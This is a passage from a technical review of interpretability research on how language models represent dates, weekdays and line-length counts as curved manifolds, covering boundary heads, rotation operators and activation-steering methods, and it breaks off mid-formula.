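A curve can also reveal how a model spaces the values of a feature. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, assume that when two values are a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their representations is some decreasing function g(d²). For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is

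2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

because g(0) = 1. Each small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the feature. Adding up the steps gives their theorem, that the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the distance travelled in the feature. The inner products of neighbouring points are enough to fix this scale, even if distant points follow no simple rule.

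Modell and colleagues tested this on text embeddings of calendar dates from an OpenAI model. Distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates, counted the short way round the year. For the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the order along the curve was almost perfect but the spacing was uneven, with recent years further apart. A scale of log(2019 − year) fitted the spacing much better, with a correlation of 0.99, though they tried this scale only after equal spacing had failed.

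On that scale, the gap from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times the gap from 1900 to 1901. An operator that moves every point along the curve by the distance from 1900 to 1910 would take 1990 only to about the middle of 1992. For the operator to add ten years to any date, the distance would have to depend on the starting year, as with the counts that blur as they grow.

Even spacing isn't enough for a transport operator, because a curve with evenly spaced points can still bend sharply in one place and gently in another, and no rotation moves such a curve along itself. For a rotation, the inner-product test has to hold at long distances as well as short ones.

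### Where the symmetry breaks

Some dates are special in real text. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the curve for history has kinks at the war years. In word embeddings, "May" sits out of place on the month circle because the word has another meaning. In Gemma, it moves to its proper place on the circle over successive layers if the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

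Tokenization causes a different kind of distortion. Gemma processes each digit of a year as a separate token, and its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar because they end in the same digits. Unequal word frequencies distort the geometry less in this theory because M divides them out, but estimates for rare words are noisier. Frequency also affects when other networks lose the pattern. In the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, the months stopped forming a circle at a smaller size than the one at which the first ten Roman numerals lost their order.

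The weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B are also unevenly spaced. *Spokes, not a Ring* measures gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, so a fixed turn of 51.4° can miss the next day by about 8°. The surrounding text is a larger source of error. In short excerpts from web pages, vectors for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, mostly because the context moved all seven days together. Removing that shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23.

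These figures imply that the centre of the circle typically moves by about 0.6 of a radius. A rotation by three days about a fixed centre would miss its target by about 1.2 radii, which is more than the distance between neighbouring days. An operator for weekdays would therefore have to find the centre from the context before rotating.

The same study looked for text whose activations lie on the arcs between the days. Activations varied with the time of day almost entirely in directions outside the weekday plane. When a sentence expressed doubt between two days, the activation moved along the line from one day towards the centre instead of along the arc between them.

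### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an SAE's latents can represent a curve. In compact capture, the same small group of latents is active everywhere on the curve, and their dictionary elements span the subspace that contains it. In tiling, different latents are active on different stretches of the curve. They call tiling "shattering" if the stretches hardly overlap, and "dilution" if many latents overlap and no compact group accounts for the curve.

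The researchers first trained SAEs on mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best when each input could use about four latents, and allowing more led to dilution. The researchers then tested five types of SAE on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructions of each curve kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which is a sign of dilution. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team is based, summarizes this work in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which describes one latent on the temperature curve that responds to cold weather and another that responds to extreme heat.

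Compact capture would make an operator easy to fit. Suppose three latents have the values 1 + ½cos(t − 120°j) for j = 0, 1 and 2. They trace a circle and never reach zero, so a linear generator can act on them directly. The generator only has to keep the codes on this one circle non-negative, so the obstacles for non-negative codes don't arise.

When latents tile a curve, they switch on and off along it, so the operator has to act on the decoded activation. The researcher must first find all the curve's latents, since a missing one leaves a gap. Dictionary elements for different parts of a curve needn't point in similar directions, and Bhalla and colleagues found that comparing directions grouped them poorly. Statistics of which latents are active together worked better, after correcting for how often each latent is active overall.

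With dilution, the weekday latents may together span six or more dimensions. A perfect fit is meaningless in that many dimensions, so the researcher should fit the operator in only the few that the curve needs.

The choice of latents can also change which operator seems natural, as it does for years. Most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Adding one year always changes the last digit but changes the decade only once in ten times. If the representation of a year is the sum of a digit part and a decade part, a single linear map can add a year only if every change of decade adds the same vector. A curved path through the decades would not meet this condition, even if a smooth operator fitted the original activations well.

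### A circle that nothing rotates

In word2vec, the vectors for the months lie on a circle, so a rotation would take January to February. But word2vec stores these vectors in a table and has no layer that could apply the rotation. Finding the same circle in Gemma is therefore not evidence that Gemma moves from month to month by rotation. *Spokes, not a Ring* also cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which a language model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't calculate with the circle.

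Other circles arise from computation. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and another to tell which of two American cities lies further north or west. The training pairs contained no correlations that could have produced a shape. The first network still learned circles, because addition required sines and cosines, and the second learned a map, because comparing cities required coordinates. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the dimensions that held these values, removing over 90% of the total, accuracy was still 94% for addition and 93% for cities. When they removed those dimensions instead, accuracy fell to 3% and 22%.

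They leave open how to separate the two kinds of geometry in a large language model. For example, the months could form a circle inherited from text that later layers also learn to use. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that theories based on co-occurrence describe a static geometry, and studies how attention transforms it from one layer to the next.

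## How a transformer compares two counts

Line breaking is the best-documented case of a language model computing with a curved representation. Emails, source code and court judgments often start a new line before any word that would run past a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits in the remaining space. The model receives only token numbers, which don't show how long the tokens are.

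Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. In one prompt, the width is 50 characters and the unfinished line ends with "also called" after 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, counting the space before it and the full stop, so the model predicts a line break. If the sentence describes tin instead, the word fits and the model writes it.

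### A curve tiled by ten features

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, which gave one vector for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these vectors. In the first three components the counts form a curve like a helix, and the other three add a more complicated twist. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Such a probe can read the count from a helix as well as from a straight line, because the count rises steadily along the helix's axis.

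Ten features from a sparse dictionary together cover the curve, with about two active at a time. For example, one is active for counts from 35 to 55 and another for counts from 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count rises, and a rotation at constant speed can't reproduce this widening exactly. Dictionaries of different sizes gave very similar ranges.

The model mostly recomputes the count at every token, whereas a transport operator could update it by moving the point along the curve by the length of each new token. One attention head in the first layer attends to the last newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Its attention to the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head converts this into characters at about four per token and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter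 than average.

Each such head writes its output close to a single ray, and the outputs of five heads sum to a curve that predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in the second layer refine this estimate, and eleven heads across the two layers reach an R² of 0.97.

### Matching a count to a width

The model represents the width of each line at the newline that ends it. An attention head can compare this width with the current count. It multiplies the current token's activation x by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and an earlier token's activation y by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score for that earlier token is the inner product

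(W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y

A function called softmax turns the scores of all earlier tokens into attention weights that add up to 1.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each count and each width. In the residual stream, the two sets of probes were only weakly related, with a highest cosine of about 0.25. Multiplying the probes by one head's query and key matrices raised the highest cosine to close to 1, and count i matched best with a slightly larger width, i + ε. They call heads that do this "boundary heads". A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

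A circle shows how one fixed matrix can do this for every width. Put count i at c(i) = (cos ωi, sin ωi), and suppose that the key matrix puts width k at c(k). If the query matrix rotates the count forward by ε characters, the score is

[exp(εωJ)c(i)]·c(k) = cos(ω(i + ε − k))

With ε = 8, a count of 42 best matches a width of 50, and a count of 92 best matches a width of 100. As a 50-character line fills, the score rises until eight characters remain and then falls.

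One circle gives a very broad peak. Six dimensions have room for three circles, and if these turn once, twice and three times over 150 characters, their average score falls much faster:

| Characters from the best match | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 30 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The last column falls below zero and then recovers. Gurnee and colleagues found similar rebounds, which they call "ringing", in the model. They attribute the ringing to fitting many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. Softmax keeps the smaller peaks from attracting much attention.

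A single head's score still doesn't determine how much space is left, because it is similar on both sides of its peak. A head that peaks at 11 characters remaining, for example, would give about the same score at 5 and at 17. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer. Each head's output varies along nearly one direction, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions, where each number of remaining characters has a distinct position.

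### Why a straight line would not work

Suppose the model stored the count i as a length along one direction and the width k as a length along another. The query and key matrices could rescale these lengths, so the score would be proportional to i·k. For a count of 42, a width of 100 would then score twice as high as a width of 50, and the score would not peak at any width in between. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason for the extra dimensions.

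The argument is weaker if the activations also contain a constant coordinate, because the score could then include i − k, which rises steadily as the line fills. That might be enough to detect the end of the line, but it would not produce a peak eight characters before it. A simple score with such a peak is −(k − i − 8)². Its expansion includes a k² term, so the key has to contain both k and k², and these two coordinates trace a parabola.

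Resolution is a further problem for a straight line. If 150 counts are equally spaced along it, either the largest count needs a very long vector or noise makes neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before each layer, after which the line covers at most 180° of angle, or about 1.2° per count. A curve can use extra dimensions to keep neighbouring counts further apart.

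The model's last step compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. Both are small, so resolution matters less and the model doesn't need such a curve. Late in the network, the two quantities vary in almost perpendicular subspaces, each with only moderate curvature, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Such a boundary predicted the correct line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

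*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) describes a tiny transformer that arranges items along a "rank line". Positions on a line are enough to determine which of two items comes first, whereas a boundary head has to detect a particular difference.

### Editing the count

To test whether the model uses the count curve, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activations in the curve's subspace at one early layer. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a newline. As a control, they did the same to random subspaces of equal size.

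They then changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt. If μ_c is the average activation for count c, the edit replaces the activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They applied it to the last two tokens at three neighbouring early layers, setting the count at the earlier token six characters lower than at the last token to keep the two consistent. Editing only the six-dimensional count subspace changed whether the model broke the line. The same kind of edit to the characters-remaining curve also changed the prediction.

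These experiments show that position on the curve affects the model's behaviour, but not that one generator can move the count. Each μ_c comes from a stored table of averages, so the edit could work just as well if the 150 averages were in no order.

Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the counting by inserting "@@" into the prompt, without editing any activations. These characters mark positions in records of code changes. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to the "@@", and the model became much less likely to predict the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

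### A shift with a fixed amount

A boundary head resembles a transport operator in that a single matrix shifts the match by roughly the same number of characters for widths from 40 to 150. Most curves don't allow this, but a curve built from waves does, as in Dorrell and colleagues' theory of grid cells. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point and find that waves fit the model's curve well, explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. But the waves don't account for the widening ranges, so the shift can only be approximate.

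The head's task is also easier than moving a point exactly. It only needs to give the right width the highest score, which many matrices could do without mapping c(i) to c(i + ε).

The differences from a transport operator are larger. Training gives each head one offset, and the text can't change it. The head uses the shift to set how much attention it pays to the newline. What it writes to the residual stream depends on that amount of attention and is not the shifted count itself.

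Compare this with subtraction by a transport operator. Starting from the width, the operator would move back by the current count:

exp(−iA)c(k) = c(k − i)

The value of i would change with every token. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the same information from a few fixed comparisons, whose outputs add up to a new curve that represents the number of characters remaining.

In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design for a different task. They trained two-layer transformers to predict cellular automata, grids in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Writing the grid as a sequence of tokens scatters those neighbours, so the model has to find them at several offsets. They prove that a transformer can do this with one head per offset, or with one head for all the offsets followed by a non-linear layer that separates the results. Neither design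 needs an operator with an adjustable amount.

### Which curve does the head rotate?

Gurnee and colleagues describe boundary heads as rotating or "twisting" one curve to align it with the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, raise a general objection to claims about angles between queries and keys. Take any invertible matrix Λ, and replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with (Λ⁻¹)ᵀW_K. The two changes cancel in every score:

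(ΛW_Q x)·((Λ⁻¹)ᵀW_K y) = (W_Q x)·(W_K y)

The model's outputs are therefore exactly the same, although its queries and keys may look different. Yao and colleagues don't discuss line breaking, but the objection applies directly to it. In the circle example, if Λ turns the plane back by ε characters, the query matrix leaves the counts where they were and the key matrix turns the widths back instead. No experiment on the model's behaviour could determine whether the head "really" rotates the counts or the widths.

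Λ can also change the cosine between a query and a key. Suppose both point at 45°, so their cosine is 1. If Λ doubles the query's first coordinate and halves its second, the key's first coordinate is halved and its second is doubled. The score stays the same, but the cosine falls to 0.47. The near-perfect alignment that Gurnee and colleagues measured therefore depends on the particular weights stored in the model, and other weights that compute the same function could lack it.

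This objection doesn't apply to the offset if we define it by scores or attention weights. Gurnee and colleagues also measured each boundary head's attention to the newline and found that it peaks at different distances from the end of the line in different heads. That result doesn't depend on the choice of Λ.

We could also test for a shared generator in a way that avoids the problem. Let N = W_QᵀW_K for each head, restricted to the count and width subspaces. Suppose that three heads have offsets of 4, 8 and 12 characters and equal overall strength. If one generator A accounts for all three, then

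N₂ = exp(4A)ᵀN₁ and N₃ = exp(8A)ᵀN₁

A researcher could fit the map that takes the first head to the second, apply it twice, and check whether the result predicts the third. The first fit will succeed whenever N₁ is invertible, so only the prediction for the third head would count as evidence. Gurnee and colleagues don't report such a test.

### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the count curve in models with public weights. It gives the following results for the layer at which a linear probe predicts the count best:

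| Model | R² of probe | Variance in three components | Steps that turn the same way | Characters per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 97% | 99% | 155 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.85 | 95% | 98% | 154 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.87 | 94% | 80% | 155 |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 79% | 58% | 177 |

The last two columns describe the plane of the two leading components. In Llama and Qwen the angle advances steadily with the count, as it would in a rotation. But T-Tech used only lines of 150 characters, so the one turn per line might result from either a fixed rate of rotation or the range of counts included in the averages. The curve for years similarly depended on the chosen range.

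T-Tech suggests that training data matter more than model size for whether a model can break lines. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech didn't test attention heads, so its results are evidence for the curve but not for how a model compares the two counts.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found similar heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences of a given length ending in a given word. Three heads in layer 18 attended to the requested length, each most strongly at a different stage of the sentence. But their plot shows progress as a fraction of the sentence, so it doesn't show whether a head responds at a fixed number of words from the end.

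The researchers then gave the model several random strings of equal length. The model stored the length at the mark that ended each string. When they replaced the activations at that mark with activations from prompts with shorter strings, the model usually ended the next string at about the shorter length. The keys for string length and the queries for current position lay on similar curves. In two of the heads, each position matched best with a roughly equal length. The third head matched earlier positions with longer lengths.

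All three heads share one key matrix, so the differences between their offsets must come from their query matrices. This would simplify the test for a shared generator, because any permitted change of coordinates has to apply to all three queries at once. The study closely replicates the original but is not independent of it, because Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether the pattern extends to bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers. The sets of averages for bracket depth and table columns were nearly one-dimensional in all three models. The set for numeric size took four or five dimensions and showed no clear order. They report that heads in Qwen3-4B twist the representations of indentation and numeric size 4 to 10 times as strongly as heads in two Gemma models,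 but the scores they list give ratios of only 2.4 to 3.8.

Their score is also a poor measure of rotation. It compares the distances between values before and after multiplication by the query matrix, and is zero if the two sets of distances are perfectly correlated. A pure rotation preserves every distance, so its score would be zero however far it turned the curve. A high score indicates distortion, which in Qwen3-4B kept indentation levels in order but scrambled numeric sizes. The distances between queries also change with Λ. Bassi and Tomar showed that swapping three directions between tokens makes the value much harder for a probe to read, but they didn't test whether the swap changes the model's output.

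Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines. The count curve appeared while the model's performance on the task was suddenly improving. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but hurt performance more and more as the curve took shape, which suggests that the model came to rely on the curve. All the lines had the same width, so the task didn't require a head that works across widths.

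### Adding by rotation

Addition comes closer to using an adjustable operator. If a number a sits at angle ωa on a circle, adding b means turning the point by ωb:

exp(ωbJ)c(a) = c(a + b)

The first coordinate of the result is cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb, so the network has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. An attention head with a fixed attention pattern can't do this because its output is linear in its input, but a non-linear layer can approximate the products. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reported circular codes in small networks trained on modular addition, the wrap-around sums that Prieto and colleagues also used.

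A network that represents numbers as points on a circle could add two numbers by rotating one point by the other's angle or by averaging the two points, so a circular code alone doesn't prove that the network rotates. On a unit circle, the midpoint of points at angles α and β is |cos((α − β)/2)| from the centre, in the direction (α + β)/2, or in the opposite direction if the cosine is negative. A later layer can recover the sum by doubling the midpoint's angle, except when the two points are opposite each other and the midpoint is at the centre. Zhong and colleagues described both methods in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

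Large language models also use periodic codes for numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reported that such models represent numbers on a helix and use it to add. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and on a study by Feucht and colleagues of questions such as "What month is four months after June?" According to that study, Llama 3.1 8B treats June as 6 and adds 4, using the same circles it uses for ordinary sums. These circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but none has a period of 12, the number of months in a year.

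The model's errors fit this account. Todd and colleagues found that it was always right when the month number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but its accuracy fell quickly for larger sums. Its accuracy over all sums up to 96 was 36.3%. If the model rotated a circle of twelve months, it would get from November to February as easily as from January to April.

They then trained small additions to the model's weights to bring the codes for the starting month and the offset closer to perfect circles, without scoring the model's answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, close to the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers. But when they copied only the improved circular coordinates into the original model, accuracy barely changed, at 37.3%.

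Line breaking gave a similar result. Llama's average error was 13.5 characters, and training it towards an ideal helix of counts reduced this to 7.3. Copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The training must therefore have changed something outside the helix that the model needs, and an operator that only moves points along the helix may also leave it unchanged.

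### Rotary position encoding

Many transformers do contain an exact one-parameter group, because their designers built it in. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair j by tθ_j, where t is the token's position in the text and θ_j is a fixed rate. If R(t) is the whole rotation, its generator has a block θ_jJ for each pair. As Yao and colleagues show, the score between a query at position t and a key at position s is

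(R(t)W_Q x)·(R(s)W_K y) = xᵀW_QᵀR(s − t)W_K y

so, as in *Group Representational Position Encoding*, the tokens' positions matter only through the distance between them.

Unlike a boundary head, RoPE rotates by an adjustable amount, but that amount is set by the token's position, which the software supplies. The rotation acts only on queries and keys, so it doesn't move a date or a count in the residual stream.

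RoPE also limits which changes of coordinates leave a model's outputs unchanged. When the rates are all different, Λ can only rotate each plane and scale it by its own factor. It can no longer stretch just one axis of a plane, as in the 45° example, but cosines can still change because Λ can scale the planes by different amounts. It can also still transfer a rotation from the queries to the keys.

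In a model with RoPE, the extra rotation could interfere with a boundary head. A 150-character line has roughly 37 tokens. A plane that turns by 1 radian per token would make almost six turns over the line, which would spoil a match between count and width. A plane that turns by 0.001 radians per token would move only about 2°. Such a head would therefore compare the counts best in slow planes. It could still use the faster planes to measure the distance back to the newline in tokens, which is a rough guide to the character count.

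## Interventions: can an operator move a date or a count?

An operator for dates should map the activation for one date to the activation for another, whatever the starting date. Researchers have often changed dates and numbers inside language models, but nearly always by inserting a value from a stored list, as with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or by following a path between two known values. These edits show which parts of an activation the model uses, but they are weaker evidence that a single matrix could turn the activation for one value into the activation for another.

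### Writing a new day onto the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to search for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped dictionary elements that point in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the result. The groups for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years each formed a circle in GPT-2, as did the groups for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

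The next test used questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly despite having both circles, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with dates.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, they edited the activation at the token for the starting day. They fitted a linear probe P that maps the first five principal components of the activation, Wx, to a point on a unit circle. To change the day to α′, they replaced the activation with

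x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all the questions and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about the new day. It usually did better than copying only the five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

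The original activation x doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so the edit replaces the old day with the new one. If the days lay on a perfect circle, rotating x by the correct number of days would reach the same point, but Engels and colleagues didn't apply a rotation. Their experiment shows that two numbers are enough to specify for the later layers which day the question mentions.

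They also inserted points off the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to 2 radii from the centre. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that an operator is accurate. If each day covers an equal sector, an operator could miss the target angle by up to 25° and still produce the right answer.

The SAE's plane worked across layers better than the probe's, which makes it better suited to a reusable rotation. At layer 8 of Mistral, where the probe was trained, an edit in the probe's plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.58 logits (scores before softmax), compared with 2.01 for an edit in the SAE's plane. When Engels and colleagues used the same two planes at layer 6, the edit in the probe's plane had almost no effect, while the edit in the SAE's plane put the new answer 2.32 logits ahead.

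### Where the model adds

Engels and colleagues concluded that the models use the circles to solve these problems. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) located the addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds months as ordinary numbers (see the previous section). They trained small subspaces at the final token so that swapping their contents between two questions would swap the starting month. This worked in more than 95% of tests just before the non-linear part of layer 18, but success fell by about 80 percentage points just after it, where swapping the answer worked almost every time. Yet a probe detected no reliable circle for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

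The two results are compatible, though they come from different models. Later layers can use the circle at the day's own token to identify which day the question mentions, even if the addition happens elsewhere.

Feucht and colleagues also copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, and the model output 14, or sometimes 114. They suggest that reasoning about months doesn't require the hundreds digit. The geometry fits this explanation. The model represents numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide evenly into 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle.

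They then changed the answer by setting the angle on each circle to 2πn′/T, where n′ is the target sum and T is the circle's period. In "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. The probes that defined the circles were trained only on ordinary sums, but the edits also worked for months, weekdays and hours.

This intervention comes close to an operator for numbers. An operator that adds one would rotate the circles with periods of 10, 5 and 2 by 36°, 72° and 180°, and its matrix raised to the power n would add n. But Feucht and colleagues set the angles directly to their target values instead of rotating the existing ones, and they enlarged each circle to ten times its natural radius. In their view, the need for such a large factor suggests that these features alone may not override the rest of the computation. A pure rotation keeps the radius unchanged,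 so it might have been too weak.

### Linear maps fitted to activations

Other researchers have fitted matrices that map one activation to another. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez and colleagues studied relations such as that between a country and its capital. They approximated the model's computation by o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the subject's activation in a middle layer and o is the final-layer activation that predicts the object. They obtained W by averaging the model's derivatives over a few examples. The approximation worked well for roughly half of the 47 relations they tried. It can't be applied twice, because its output belongs to a different layer from its input. For most relations a second application would also be meaningless, since a capital, for example, doesn't have a capital.

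Szablewski and Masiak fitted Activation Transport Operators, v̂ = Tv + b, between layers of Gemma 2 2B. These operators are distinct from exp(tA), as explained in the first section. Over short gaps, R² was above 0.95 for many SAE features. They estimated that about 2,198 of the model's 2,304 dimensions carry information linearly to the next layer, but only 1,291 do so across ten layers. They also replaced the activations at five of 256 positions with the predicted ones while the model ran. For gaps of fewer than five layers, this damaged the model's predictions less than 1.2% as much as setting those activations to zero did. For a gap of ten layers, the figure was 7.1%.

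The maps would compose if the map from layer 2 to layer 6, followed by the map from layer 6 to layer 10, gave the map from layer 2 to layer 10. Szablewski and Masiak score each map over its own gap between layers and do not report this comparison. A successful test would show that information about a date is preserved across layers, but it would not change the date.

*LAG-XAI* (Mazurets, Barmak and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses the language of Lie groups. It models paraphrase as x′ = Ax + t, where x and x′ are embeddings of two sentences with the same meaning, produced by a separate network, Sentence-BERT. On pairs of Twitter messages, the map's error separated paraphrases from other pairs with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for a non-linear classifier. The paper reports that A hardly stretches the space and has a stable rotation angle of about 28°.

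The angle is hard to interpret because paraphrase works in both directions. If each pair could equally well appear in the opposite order, the same A should take x to x′ and x′ back to x, but applying a 28° rotation twice gives a 56° rotation, which doesn't return to the start. The angle may instead reflect the order of sentences in the collection, or noise in estimating a large matrix.

These accuracy figures are for applying the map once, by an amount that can't be adjusted. Mazurets and colleagues describe paraphrase as a continuous flow but avoid computing the logarithm of A because they consider it too computationally demanding in 768 or more dimensions. Computing it once takes a modest multiple of 768³ (about 450 million) operations, which a laptop can handle. A real logarithm of A may not exist, which is a harder problem than the amount of computation.

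### Turning within a plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, do steer by rotation. They choose a plane spanned by perpendicular unit vectors a and b, where a is usually the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, scaled to length 1. If p is the part of an activation h that lies in the plane, steering to an angle φ gives

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos φ · a + sin φ · b)

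The rest of the activation stays the same, and so does its length. They apply the method to emotions, among other behaviours.

Adding a vector also amounts to a rotation if the model rescales the activation afterwards, as modern transformers do before each layer. Vu and Nguyen point out that this rotation is always less than 180° and is in the plane containing h and the added vector, so the plane differs from one activation to another. If the model rescales between edits, adding d twice also no longer has the same effect as adding 2d once. Suppose h has length 1 and is at 90° to a unit vector d. Adding d and rescaling leaves h at 45° to d, and repeating this leaves it at 22.5°. Adding 2d at once leaves it at 26.6°.

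The formula above doesn't add amounts either, because it sends every activation to the same angle and applying it again changes nothing. An operator would turn each activation by the same amount, moving Monday to Thursday and Friday to Monday. We can check the difference with dates, because we know which day is correct, but not with emotions, because nobody knows what three more units of joy should be.

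### Following the curve

If the values lie on a curve, a steering method can follow it without any rotation. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and people's ages (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They asked the model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and reduced the averages to 64 principal components. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve through the averages in order.

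To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they wrote 50 points along the spline into the model, one at a time, and recorded its predictions. For comparison, they also steered along a straight line between the Tuesday and Friday averages, which is equivalent to adding a growing multiple of one vector. Along the spline, the model's favoured answer moved from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, which they call "teleportation".

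They scored each path by how far the predictions strayed from the model's normal ones. If p is the list of predicted probabilities at one point on the path, and q is the nearest list on a curve fitted to the model's normal predictions, the distance is

−log Σ √(p_i q_i)

which is zero when p and q are identical. Accumulating this distance along the path gives its "energy". The last two columns of the table show how well distances between activations match distances between predictions.

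| Values | Energy on spline | Energy on straight line | Correlation along spline | Correlation along straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The straight line's energy is 2.8 times as high on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would move the predictions smoothly from one value to the next. The resulting paths followed the spline with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line.

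These results are good evidence that the curve matters for values in between. But both paths end at the same average activation, so the two methods are equally good at turning Tuesday into Friday. A path also gets a better energy score for passing through Wednesday and Thursday, which may not matter to someone who only wants Friday. Finally, Wurgaft and colleagues used each vector only between the two values that define it. They didn't compare the methods by applying the Tuesday-to-Friday edit to Saturday, where an operator's main advantage over a vector would appear.

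In-between values matter more for a truly continuous quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the bell curve's mean and spread. The average activations for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, formed a curved path. Starting at the average for 300 and adding half the vector from there to the average for 700 brought the predicted mean to about 500 but made the predicted distribution much too wide. Following a spline along the curved path kept the width close to 100. Sarfati and colleagues plot these results but don't give a score for the difference.

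They also found that the activations across combinations of mean and spread aren't just the sum of a part for the mean and a part for the spread. A vector that shifts the mean correctly at one spread may therefore fail at another. A matrix can in principle handle this, because the change it makes depends on the activation it acts on.

A spline needs labelled averages, and someone has to decide whether their order is a line or a loop. Bhalla and colleagues need labels too for their simpler path, which joins the averages for successive ranges of temperature or colour with straight segments. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed both requirements. They trained an encoder φ so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the distance between the predictions they lead to. If J_φ is the matrix of φ's derivatives, a small step δ has squared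 length

δᵀ(J_φᵀJ_φ + εI)δ

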